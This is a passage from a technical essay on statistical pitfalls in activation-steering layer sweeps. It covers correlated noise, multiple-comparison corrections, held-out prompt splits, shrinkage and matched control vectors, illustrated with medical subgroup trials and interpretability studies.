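### A band of negative layers

These calculations treat the layers as independent, but layers tested on the same prompts share much of their noise. Suppose no layer has a true effect, and the estimates have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring layers and 0.81 between layers two apart. If an unlucky batch of prompts gives layer 15 a z-score of −2, the expected z-scores are −1.8 at layers 14 and 16, and −1.6 at layers 13 and 17. The result looks like a smooth dip five layers wide, but the four neighbours don't independently confirm an effect at layer 15 because they share its noise.

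When layers are highly correlated, their agreement confirms very little. If every pair among five layers has a correlation of 0.9, averaging the five reduces the standard error by only 4% relative to a single layer, compared with 55% if the layers were independent. The average is about as precise as one taken over 1.1 independent layers.

Correlated noise across layers makes false reversals rarer but more convincing. In an extreme case, the 32 layers form eight independent blocks, and the four layers in each block share all their noise. The chance of significant results in both directions then drops from 30% to 3%. But every false effect covers four layers in a row, which looks much more like a functional region of the network than a single odd layer does.

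A lone negative layer between two clearly positive neighbours is harder to explain by the sample of prompts. If the estimates at adjacent layers have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is less than half that of either layer alone, so noise rarely separates them by much. A better explanation is something specific to that layer, which could be a real effect or a fault such as a vector pointing the wrong way.

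If the vectors at all layers come from the same training pairs, a quirk in those pairs can affect a whole band of layers at once. More test prompts won't remove this shared error, which is another reason to rebuild the vectors from resampled pairs.

### What happened in medicine

The best-known chance reversal in medicine comes from ISIS-2, a trial of treatments for suspected heart attacks in 17,187 patients at 417 hospitals (*Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither*, 1988). Aspirin clearly saved lives, with 804 deaths among patients given it and 1,016 among those given placebo. But when the researchers divided the patients by star sign, aspirin appeared to raise mortality by 9% (standard error 13) in those born under Gemini or Libra and to lower it by 28% (standard error 5) in everyone else, as quoted in SHEU's *Astrology, aspirin and your heart*.

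CTSU, the Oxford unit that ran the trial, uses this as an example of a subgroup chosen partly because its result looks striking. CTSU's table lists 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo for the two signs. For the other ten, it lists 564 and 869, but the first figure should be 654 to match the totals.

An ordinary interaction test would have found the difference between the star signs significant. The two effects differ by 37 percentage points with a standard error of about 14, which gives a z-score of 2.7 and a p-value of 0.008. But there are 66 ways to pick two star signs out of twelve, and multiplying the p-value by 66 to correct for this gives about 0.5. The evidence that aspirin harmed anyone was also weak. The 9% increase is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, so the Gail–Simon test would not have found a reversal.

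Calculated from the death counts, aspirin's overall benefit is about five standard errors from zero. If the trial is split into twelve equal groups, the same benefit is only 5/√12 = 1.4 standard errors from zero in each group. Even if aspirin helps everyone equally, there is about a 60% chance that it will appear harmful in at least one group by chance alone.

The same arithmetic applies when a researcher divides prompts by topic or language. It doesn't apply to layers, because every layer gets all the prompts. To check a result for topics, a researcher can run an astrology test by assigning the prompts at random to groups of the same sizes as the real topics. The researcher repeats this several thousand times and counts how often the most negative random group is at least as negative as the most negative real topic. SHEU asks whether we would be so quick to laugh if the subdivision had fitted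 our assumptions. "Legal prompts" and "medical prompts" sound like sensible groups, so a false result for them would probably get into a paper.

Medical researchers have often claimed such differences without testing them. *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials*, a review of trials for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, found 11 trials in which researchers claimed that a treatment worked differently in some group. They reported an interaction test in only three. Five of the 11 trials had missed their main goal, four had reached it, and the other two had not clearly defined one. A disappointing average may well encourage people to look for a subgroup, and people studying a steering vector with a poor average effect have the same reason to search.

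Many subgroup findings fail to replicate. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (Panaro, Röver and Friede, 2026) provides some evidence against the explanation that the interaction was real but depended on the conditions of the first trial. Panaro and colleagues collected 3,062 meta-analyses that compared a treatment's effect in two groups of patients, and estimated how much the difference between the groups varied from trial to trial. For odds ratios, the typical standard deviation between trials was about 0.05 on the log scale, or roughly 5%, compared with about 0.27, or roughly 31%, for the treatment effect itself.

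This measures the stability of interactions, not their size. If real interactions vary little between trials, one that appears in a single trial and disappears in the next is more likely to be noise. One weakness of the estimate is that most of these meta-analyses contained only two or three trials. When Panaro and colleagues used just five meta-analyses of odds ratios, the two standard deviations were almost equal, so the difference appears only in a large collection.

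One of their examples is a more believable interaction. In six trials of intravenous iron for heart failure, the treatment reduced hospitalisations and cardiovascular deaths less in women than in men. The combined ratio of the two effects was 1.40, with a 95% interval from 1.05 to 1.86 in the original analysis. Only two trials had an interval that excluded 1, but the estimates from all six were in the same direction.

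The medical figures themselves don't transfer to neural networks, where a sign change might be stable across prompts but differ between models. A reversal that disappears on fresh prompts in the same model is probably noise. If it disappears in a different model, the cause could just as easily be a difference between the models.

### Running the analysis on an untrained network

In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning it with MRI. Using the standard analysis, they found spots in its brain that apparently predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews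 and, at each layer, correlated the activations along each of several principal components with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05, even though the weights were random.

A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those results, as the researchers themselves point out. Their harder cases involve effects that are far above chance but no larger than an untrained network produces. To find them, the researchers run the entire analysis on B randomised networks and compute

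p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

They applied this with B = 100 to *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the untrained copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the untrained copies only in the middle layers. The negative results don't show that the other layers lack the information, because much of the information about parts of speech is already present in the token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token before the first layer) and survives a pass through random layers.

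Their third experiment is the most relevant to layer sweeps. In Pythia-160m, a small model, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything after them, then probed for the latitude and longitude of place names. The probe explained 45% of the variation at the embeddings and 38% at the last layer. A trend across depth can therefore appear in a network with untrained layers, so a downward slope is not enough to show that later layers have learned to remove information.

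These experiments used probes, so the test has to be adapted for steering. The researcher would repeat the whole procedure on each random network, including building the vectors and choosing the layers, and record a standardised score for the strongest reversal. But an untrained model produces gibberish and has no refusals to raise or lower, so it may be too weak a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists less drastic alternatives, including shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. Shuffling suits CAA well. The researcher randomly swaps the matching and opposite answers within the training pairs, builds a vector from them, scales it to the length of the real one, and repeats the sweep in the trained model. This shows how often directions unrelated to the behaviour produce a reversal as strong as the real one.

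A researcher who tests each layer separately needs many random runs. With B = 100 runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, but correcting for 32 layers requires a p-value of 0.0016, which takes 639 runs. Recording only the strongest reversal from each complete sweep leaves a single comparison, so 19 runs are enough for a p-value of 0.05.

### Counting and correcting

Any correction depends on a complete count of what the researcher tried. A study with 32 layers, three strengths, four contexts and two ways of scoring the output has 768 results. If steering did nothing, about 38 of them would be significant at the 5% level on average, half in each direction. Discarded vectors, alternative judge prompts and changes to the tokens that receive the vector also belong in the count if the researcher would have reported a reversal in any of them.

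Correcting for the search requires fewer extra prompts than one might expect. The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false finding among all the comparisons. The Bonferroni correction keeps it below 5% by setting the significance threshold for each comparison to 5% divided by the number of comparisons. The table shows this threshold and the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of −0.1 standard deviations.

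| Comparisons | Threshold for the z-score | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with its direction predicted | 1.645 | 620 |
| 8 | 2.73 | 1,280 |
| 32 | 3.16 | 1,600 |
| 128 | 3.55 | 1,930 |
| 384 | 3.83 | 2,180 |

Correcting for 384 comparisons instead of 32, as when each is repeated at three strengths in four contexts, takes only 36% more prompts, so there is little excuse for leaving the extra comparisons out of the count.

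Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the estimates are correlated. The simultaneous band described earlier solves this for layers. Bornkamp, Lu and Bretz (2026), in *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots*, use a similar method for overlapping groups of patients. Their example, simulated to resemble a real heart trial, has 1,408 subgroups defined by one or two characteristics. They estimate an individual effect for each patient and subtract the overall effect. Then they flip the signs of these differences at random, recalculate all 1,408 subgroup results, and record the largest standardised deviation. Repeating this many times shows how large that deviation tends to be when every patient has the same true effect. Each flip changes a patient's contribution to every subgroup they belong to, so the method accounts for the overlap.

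They plot each subgroup's effect against its size. Small groups scatter widely and large ones stay close to the overall effect, which gives the plot the shape of a funnel. If individual effects all have the same standard deviation σ, the edges of the funnel are at

D ± qσ√(1/nⱼ − 1/n)

where D is the overall effect, nⱼ the size of the group, n the total number of patients, and q the threshold from the random flips.

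The same method applies to steering, with prompts in place of patients. Suppose 1,000 prompts cover 20 equally common topics, with an overall effect of +0.10 logits and a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. With a Bonferroni threshold of 3.02, the funnel for a topic of 50 prompts runs from −0.32 to +0.52, so a topic with an effect of −0.25 is unremarkable. A topic outside the funnel differs from the average but may still have a positive effect, so its sign needs a separate test.

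Chen and colleagues recommend one global test of whether effects vary before looking at individual subgroups. If the test gives little evidence of variation, they treat any ranking of the subgroups as mostly noise. A simultaneous band controls the errors without this test, but when the list of topics is long, the test is still useful for judging how seriously to take the list.

### False-discovery control and the rare sign

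The *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among all reported results, is a less strict target. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, is to sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and report the first k results.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, apply this to a sign reversal between sentence types. They used a probe trained on grammatical distance to measure how far apart a subject and its verb are in a model's activations. They predicted that, compared with the baseline "What did she see him eat?", the subject and verb would be closer together in "What did she think he ate?" ("he" and "ate") and further apart in "What did she expect him to eat?" ("him" and "eat"). They tested this at every layer of 13 models using 1,000 sets of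 three sentences, and treated the sentences in each set as related rather than independent.

The paper reports the fraction of layers where the effect is significant in the predicted direction, rather than the best layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first effect met this criterion at 26 of 32 layers and the second at all 32. Across the 13 models, the lowest fraction was 22 of 40 layers. The paper calls reporting only the peak opportunistic, particularly when different effects peak at different layers. For a related pair of words in the same sentences, the two effects peaked at different layers in every model.

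This is a good way to summarise a sweep, and the result is solid because both signs were predicted in advance and hold at most layers. However, the layers in that fraction are not independent confirmations, because neighbouring layers are tested on the same sentences and share much of their computation. Agreement across 13 models is stronger evidence, although models from the same family are hardly independent either.

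False-discovery control works much less well for the reversal that people usually find in a steering sweep, where most layers are positive and one or two are negative. Suppose 25 of 32 layers have overwhelming positive effects and the other seven have none. After those 25 findings, the next layer passes with any p-value up to 0.05 × 26/32 = 0.041, so the chance that at least one of the seven passes with a negative sign is about 13%. The false discovery rate across the whole sweep stays far below 5% because one mistake among 26 findings is a small share, but the claim that the effect reverses depends entirely on that mistake.

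Strong positive results should not make the test for negative ones easier to pass. Researchers can prevent this by correcting the one-sided p-values for negative effects separately. In the example, the seven layers would then face a threshold of 0.05/32 = 0.0016 until at least one negative effect is convincing by itself. With this approach, reporting a weak positive effect as negative also counts as an error, which matters because a reversal is a claim about signs.

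### Choosing layers on one set of prompts and testing on another

Picking the most extreme layers exaggerates their effects. With 32 independent layers and no true effects, the lowest z-score is about −2.1 on average and the highest about +2.1. A researcher who compares these two layers as if they were chosen in advance typically gets a z-score of 2.9 for the difference, or p = 0.004. The expected difference between the same two layers on fresh prompts is zero.

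Researchers can guard against chance reversals by choosing layers on one set of prompts and measuring the effects on another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use such a split in a sweep of ten depths in each of three models. They built a range of directions, from one suited to detecting a concept to the mean difference that CAA uses, and tested whether any of them steers better than the mean difference. For truthfulness, they chose the best direction at each layer on about half of 409 held-out questions and tested it on the rest. They scored each direction by how much it changed the strength of the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one.

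At layers 36 and 42 of Gemma, the directions that looked best on the first half of the questions moved the score the wrong way on the second half, by −0.022 and −0.028. Both changes are tiny compared with the effect of about +0.59 for the chosen direction at layer 21. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the sign is not stable across the two halves, which seems right. If they had used a single set of questions, they could have reported a successful direction at both layers.

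They also don't treat negative effects close to zero as sign reversals. At layer 4 of LLaMA, the mean difference changed the truthfulness score by −0.016, compared with +0.455 at layer 10. They say that the mean difference doesn't steer at layer 4, and they don't count other directions as improvements for beating it there. They handle sentiment at layer 6 of Gemma the same way, where the effect was −0.0005 on the second half and +0.002 over both halves.

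The sweep used a separate limit on side effects at each layer, so the layers did not receive comparable doses. It also was not corrected for multiple comparisons. For truthfulness in Gemma, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference at only one of the ten layers, layer 15. Even if no direction were better, ten independent tests would produce at least one such success up to 22% of the time, so this result needs replication. The nine successes across all three models are much harder to attribute to chance.

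Splitting the prompts also reduces statistical power. Suppose one of 32 independent layers has a true effect of −0.1 standard deviations, the others have none, and the researcher has 1,240 prompts. If the researcher uses half the prompts to choose a layer, they will pick the right one about 65% of the time. A test on the other half will then confirm it 80% of the time, for an overall chance of 52%. Testing all 32 layers on all 1,240 prompts with the corrected threshold of 3.16 succeeds 64% of the time.

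For a plain layer sweep, a correction is therefore usually better than a split. Splitting is more useful when the choices are hard to count, for example when a researcher reads outputs, invents a category of prompts and rewrites the scoring rule. New prompts are often easy enough to generate that a researcher can do both. All the sentences from one template should stay on the same side of the split, or chance patterns in the first half will reappear in the second.

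### Shrinking estimates towards their neighbours

A correction changes the threshold but not the exaggerated estimate. *Shrinkage* pulls the estimate towards related ones. Panaro and colleagues describe the general approach for clinical trials. If all trials have the same true effect, the best estimate for each is the common average. If they have nothing in common, the best estimate for each is its own result. Between these extremes, each estimate moves part of the way towards the average.

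For layers, the neighbours are a more sensible target than the average of the whole sweep. A simple formula is

shrunken effect = (D/s² + N/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

where D is the layer's own estimate, s its standard error, N the average of its neighbours, and τ how much true effects typically differ from those of neighbouring layers. Suppose layer 15 has an estimate of −0.06 with a standard error of 0.10, and its neighbours average +0.25. If τ is 0.10, the shrunken effect is about +0.10 and the reversal disappears. If τ is 0.30, it is −0.03 and the sign survives.

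The result depends on τ, so the researcher has to estimate τ from the whole sweep or from earlier sweeps. Panaro and colleagues warn that standard methods tend to return a τ of zero when there are few estimates. A τ of zero would erase every difference between layers.

The formula also assumes that errors at different layers are independent and that the neighbours' average is exact. If the errors were correlated at 0.9, the gap of 0.31 between layer 15 and the average of its two nearest neighbours would be about eight standard errors. Noise would be a poor explanation for it, and shrinking the estimate to +0.10 would hide a real difference between the layers. But the formula would barely shrink a false dip across five correlated layers, because the neighbours share the same error. A better version uses the full table of correlations between layers, which the researcher can calculate from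 the per-prompt effects. Any smoothing can blur an abrupt change, so the same chart should also show the unshrunken estimates.

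## Finding the mechanism behind a confirmed reversal

Gefitinib is a lung cancer drug that blocks EGFR, a protein involved in cell growth. In some tumours, a mutation in the EGFR gene keeps the protein permanently active. *Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma* (Mok, Wu and colleagues, 2009) reports the IPASS trial, which randomly assigned 1,217 patients in East Asia to gefitinib or chemotherapy. The hazard ratio in the table is the rate of disease progression or death on gefitinib divided by the rate on chemotherapy, so a value below 1 favours gefitinib. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrank by a set amount.

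| Patients | Number | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Response rate, gefitinib | Response rate, chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR mutation | 261 | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.64) | 71.2% | 47.3% |
| No EGFR mutation | 176 | 2.85 (2.05 to 3.98) | 1.1% | 23.5% |
| All patients | 1,217 | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.85) | 43.0% | 32.2% |

The two subgroup intervals imply z-scores of about 5 and 6 in opposite directions, so the Gail–Simon p-value is below one in a million and chance is not a serious explanation. Doctors also have other reasons to believe this reversal. The mutation is in the gene for the protein that the drug blocks, and a laboratory can test a tumour for the mutation before treatment starts. Results from an earlier trial also pointed the same way, as 37.5% of 16 patients with the mutation responded to gefitinib, compared with 2.6% of 116 without it.

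Later trials needed to test the IPASS result further because Mok and colleagues had classed their planned mutation analysis as exploratory and had usable tumour samples from only 437 patients. *Gefitinib or chemotherapy for non-small-cell lung cancer with mutated EGFR* (2010) tested the drug only in patients with the mutation and found a hazard ratio of 0.30 (0.22 to 0.41). For patients without it, The ASCO Post reports a meta-analysis of eleven trials in which drugs of this type did worse than chemotherapy, with a hazard ratio of 1.41. That is much closer to 1 than the 2.85 in IPASS, but the effect has the same sign. Seven of the eleven trials relied on a test that can miss mutations, which would put some patients who benefit into the mutation-free group and make the reversal look smaller.

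The mutation also explained a second reversal in the same trial. Over all patients, those on chemotherapy did better for the first six months, and those on gefitinib did better afterwards. Within each mutation group, the survival curves did not cross. The reversal came from mixing patients who did badly on gefitinib early with patients who did well on it for a long time.

Only one of the patients without the mutation responded to gefitinib, so the simplest reading of the table is that the drug did almost nothing for them while chemotherapy did some good. The table therefore doesn't show that gefitinib made their tumours grow. A steering vector can look harmful for the same reason when it is scored against a random vector instead of the unsteered model.

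### A reversal with a known cause inside a network

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* describes the closest counterpart in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Part of the state is a bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves. At one written state, they changed a small part of the layer 12 activations to encode the opposite bit, without changing the written text.

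If the model computes from the edited value, its next bit should be the result of applying the next move to that value under the task's rules. The model produced that bit 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in random directions. When the researchers kept the edited state but swapped the next move for one that requires the other bit, the model's answer usually changed accordingly. The same edit therefore makes a 1 more likely before one move and less likely before another.

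As with the EGFR mutation, a researcher can check the next move before intervening and use it to predict the direction of the effect. But the researchers built this task around a known rule. Nobody has such a rule for refusal or sycophancy, so researchers usually propose a mechanism, work out what it predicts, and look for an experiment that could prove it wrong.

### Later layers that push back

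When researchers disable part of a language model, later components often change their output in a way that makes up for some of the loss. This is *self-repair*. Later layers could respond to a steering vector in the same way. If the vector's direct effect is dα and later layers cancel a share c of it, the total effect is

(1 − c) · d · α

With c = 0.6, the effect is weak but still has the intended sign. It reverses only if c is greater than 1, which means the later layers subtract more than the researcher added. To explain a reversal, the researcher therefore has to show that the model overcompensates for the change, not just that it compensates.

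Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair isn't a special response to damage. In four models, they looked at how individual later units react when the strength of an earlier signal changes, and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose of the intervention, "own" is the part of the unit's effect that doesn't depend on the dose, and the sign of γ determines whether the unit counteracts or reinforces the change. The line fitted 68 of 81 directions. On this account, the counteracting units always behave this way, and ablation only makes it visible. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) supports the general idea, reporting that layers correct earlier layers several times on nearly every token of an ordinary run.

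With a fixed slope, subtracting the unsteered run removes the "own" part and leaves an effect proportional to the steering strength. If the slopes add up to a reversal, the effect should therefore be negative at small strengths as well as large ones. A reversal that appears only at high strength needs another explanation, such as curvature in the model's response.

The most direct test is to stop the suspected component from responding to the steering vector. The researcher records the component's output in the unsteered run, then steers the model while holding the component at those recorded values. If the component causes the reversal, the effect should return to its intended sign. Holding the output at recorded values is better than setting it to zero, which would also remove the component's normal contribution. Adding the vector just after the component should also restore the sign, because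 the component then never receives it.

Without such a test, researchers can easily overestimate the role of later layers. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tried to change how happy or sad a Llama model judged a story to be. Steering along a linear probe's direction failed at one layer but worked when applied to seven layers at once. They attribute the single-layer failure to later layers correcting the change. But steering seven layers also applies a larger total push, and a direction that is good for reading a concept may not be one the model uses. An ordinary mean-difference vector worked at a single layer. Later layers could still be correcting the change, but they would have to cancel the probe's direction without cancelling the mean-difference vector.

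Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, give a more specific example of layers working against each other. They studied maths solutions in which the model's only error is one wrong plus or minus sign. In Qwen-2.5-72B, layers 75 and 78 push toward a minus whichever sign the model writes. Layer 77 pushes toward a plus, most strongly when the model writes one. Adding the same vector at layer 76 and after layer 77 could plausibly have different effects, because only the first change would pass through layer 77.

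### Copy suppression

Some components oppose earlier ones only under particular conditions. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of a word if earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text.

Suppose a steering vector promotes the word "happy". Adding it before the head could trigger suppression when "happy" is already in the prompt, but adding it after the head could not. If the suppression were strong enough, the vector's effect would have opposite signs at the two layers, but only on prompts that contain the word.

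The copy suppression explanation is easy to test. The researcher takes the prompts where steering had a negative effect, replaces the earlier "happy" with an unrelated word, and steers again. If the effect is still negative, copy suppression isn't the cause. A synonym would be a poor replacement because the head also seems to suppress words with related meanings. If the model has saved training checkpoints, the researcher can also check whether the reversal appears around the same point in training as the suppressing head.

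*Copy Suppression* suggests that such heads may form to restrain early heads that copy words too readily, but notes that a head's original purpose may differ from its main function after training. Only the function in the trained model matters for explaining a reversal.

### A direction whose meaning changes with depth

The same vector may represent different things at different layers. If so, the sign of a fixed vector's effect at each layer should match the sign of its cosine similarity to the vector built for the behaviour at that layer, and rebuilding the vector at every layer should remove the reversal. If the reversal persists after rebuilding, at equal relative doses, that is evidence against this explanation.

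*Small Vectors, Big Effects* shows why the cosine has to be clearly negative to explain a reversal. The changes made at early layers became almost orthogonal to the later layers' own vectors, yet the vectors trained at most layers improved the model's maths, so vectors with low similarity still had effects of the same sign. A cosine near zero suggests that one layer's vector will do little at another layer, not that it will do the opposite.

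Vectors added at different earlier layers also produced similar changes at the final layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average changes from any two of these starting layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. The exception was the vector added at the final layer, at about 0.21. That vector mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Comparing the last layer with an earlier one would therefore mean comparing a choice of opening word with a change that later layers still have to process.

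The study contains one real change of sign, between models rather than layers. Vectors trained on the maths version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the base version 74% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. In the instruction-tuned version, they lowered performance by 34% of the improvement that model got from its own vectors. This was the only negative result among fourteen such transfers, so I would want to see it repeated before looking for a cause.

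Another way to follow a vector through the network is to add it at one layer and subtract it at a later one. If the layers in between have converted the vector into something else, its effect should survive the subtraction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* applied this test to fourteen vectors for simple language tasks, seven in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model. For all fourteen, subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect first survived subtraction at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

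By those depths, adding and subtracting control vectors in the same way had also begun to change the answers. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the model quickly turns the vector into a lasting representation of the task. It also doesn't show how later layers use the vector.

This test can help distinguish compensation from a change of meaning. If later layers have responded to v by writing −cv, subtracting v leaves −cv behind, and the remaining effect should be opposite to that of v at that depth. If they have not responded, subtraction should leave no effect. The control vectors are essential because any large intervention leaves some disturbance behind.

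### Early layers read the question, late layers write the answer

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave three models questions such as "Four months from January is". They used all 144 combinations of twelve months and twelve intervals. In one intervention, they shifted the activation of the starting month toward another month. In the other, they shifted the activation of the last token, where the model produces its answer, toward another answer. They measured

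C = change in [logit(new answer) − logit(old answer)]

Changing the starting month had its main effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the last token had its main effect in the last third. The switch was sharp, and it also appeared when the interval was changed instead of the month, and in similar tasks about weekdays and clock times.

These effects appear and fade with depth rather than reverse. But a vector that acts on every token could produce a reversal. Suppose it points from January to February. Steering early in the network would change the question to "Four months from February" and favour June, while steering late might push the answer itself toward February. The score logit(June) − logit(February) would then rise with early steering and fall with late steering.

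This explanation depends on which tokens receive the vector, so the researcher can test it by steering them separately. Steering only the starting month should preserve the early effect and remove the late one, and steering only the last token should do the opposite. If steering the starting month in late layers still lowers the score, the explanation is wrong.

"Early input, late output" could be used to explain any reversal after the fact, so the depth of the switch should come from a separate experiment like Haim and McNamee's. If the switch is at layer 21 and the reversal is between layers 9 and 11, the two probably have little to do with each other.

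### When the vector follows a label

A vector may seem to encode a correct answer when it really favours a particular output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests this by keeping the task the same and swapping which of two arbitrary labels stands for the correct answer. Let g₀ be the change in preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same change when label 1 is correct. Then

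S = (g₀ − g₁) / 2

T = (g₀ + g₁) / 2

A vector that represents "correct answer" would raise label 0 under one label assignment and lower it under the other, giving a positive S and a T of zero. A vector that raises label 0 under both assignments would give a positive T and an S of zero. The researchers found S = −0.315 and T = −1.094 in Qwen, and S = −0.250 and T = +0.225 in Llama. Together, S and T determine the effect under each assignment.

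| Model | g₀ (label 0 correct) | g₁ (label 1 correct) | Change toward the correct label: label 0 correct | Change toward the correct label: label 1 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.409 | −0.779 | −1.409 | +0.779 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.025 | +0.475 | −0.025 | −0.475 |

In Qwen, steering moved the answer toward label 1 under both assignments. The effect changes sign between the two assignments if only the correct answer is scored, as with the fixed push toward "A" described earlier. In Llama, steering moved the answer toward the wrong label when label 1 was correct and had almost no effect otherwise.

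Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%, so confusion about the instructions doesn't fully explain the result, particularly in Qwen. Restricting the analysis to pairs that the model solved under both assignments made S more negative. This is good evidence against an abstract "correct answer" signal, but it doesn't explain why S is negative rather than zero.

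Agarwal and colleagues' minus-writing layers cause the same problem without steering. If the score measures support for whichever sign the model writes, layer 75 of Qwen-2.5-72B contributes positively when the model writes a minus and negatively when it writes a plus, even though the layer pushes toward a minus in both cases.

A similar test works for behaviours that have no labels. Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. They used two models and two ways of scoring the answers. Steering improved the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. One would expect this from a vector that makes the model disagree with people, and the reversal makes sense once answers are scored by agreement with the user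 instead of truth.

### What counts as a matched control

All of these tests need to show that the result is specific to the vector. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared each task vector with other directions of the same length. On the study's scale, where patching all later layers scores 1, the task vector scored +0.82 in Llama and a random direction scored −0.32. A researcher who found −0.32 for a real vector at another layer could read it as a reversal, even though a random direction can produce the same score. In Qwen, the task vector scored 0.54 and a vector for a different task scored 0.67, so the task vector's effect wasn't specific to the task.

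Vectors of equal length can disrupt the model by different amounts, depending on their direction. SteerCheck, the August 2026 audit by Luo and colleagues, instead matches vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. It measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For every direction, Luo and colleagues searched for the strength that gave a divergence between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour scores, so they could not tune the strength to get a preferred result.

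They then compared a CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 960 control directions, 320 from each of three families. *Isotropic* directions are chosen uniformly at random. *PCA* directions are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. *Sign-randomised* directions are computed from the same training pairs as the real vector, but the order of each pair is randomly kept or reversed before averaging. The real vector had an effect of +4.23.

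| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that matched or beat the real vector | Spread of cosines with the real vector (standard deviation) | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The real vector's average effect passed the test against the isotropic and PCA families. It failed against the sign-randomised family, where its corrected p-value was 0.016, above the limit of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. The last two columns help explain why. The four controls that matched or beat the real vector had cosines with it between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were nearly the same vector.

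Scrambling the pairs leaves much of the original direction. If every pair differs by the same vector d, reversing about half of them at random makes the average shorter, but it still points along d or −d unless the reversed and unreversed pairs cancel exactly. Scaling the average back up then recovers the original direction or its opposite. Using more pairs doesn't remove this direction, because the part along d and the total length shrink at the same rate.

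With real pairs, Luo and colleagues estimate the spread of the cosines as

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the real vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square. A is close to 1 when the pair differences lie mostly along the real vector. Here it was 0.61, near the measured spread of 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, simulated spreads ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. All of these came from two related Qwen series, so other models could differ.

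This matters for the shuffled-pair controls suggested earlier for layer sweeps. If the researcher shuffles separately at each layer, one control may point roughly along the real vector and the next roughly against it. The controls will then produce large reversals too, and a real one will look ordinary. Using the same shuffle at every layer should reduce the problem, as should reversing exactly half of the pairs, which cancels whatever they all share. Luo and colleagues used a balanced design like this in a later experiment, although their alignment figures don't apply to it. In either case, the researcher should report the cosines.

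The isotropic controls are easier to interpret, but they are a weaker test. They had an average effect of +1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's, despite being almost orthogonal to it. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 with the real vector averaged 73% of its effect. Beating random directions therefore shows that the vector works better than an arbitrary push, but not that it is the one direction the model uses for the behaviour.

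Researchers need controls just as much when they claim to have undone an effect. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes interventions that give models aphasia-like language problems, and attempts to undo those problems by steering. Steering with random vectors of equal length also undid most of the impairments. Similarly, restoring the intended sign of a reversed effect is weak evidence for a mechanism if a random vector would also have restored it.

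### When several pathways are enough

Holding a component fixed tests whether the reversal depends on it. The opposite experiment inserts the component's output from the steered run into an unsteered run, which tests whether that output alone can produce the negative effect. The table shows the expected results for two components, A and B, under three simple arrangements.

| Arrangement | Hold A fixed | Hold B fixed | Hold both fixed | Insert one steered output |
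|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A causes the reversal | Reversal disappears | Reversal remains | Reversal disappears | Only A's output produces the negative effect |
| Either is enough | Reversal remains | Reversal remains | Reversal disappears | Either output produces it |
| Both are necessary | Reversal disappears | Reversal disappears | Reversal disappears | Neither output produces it |

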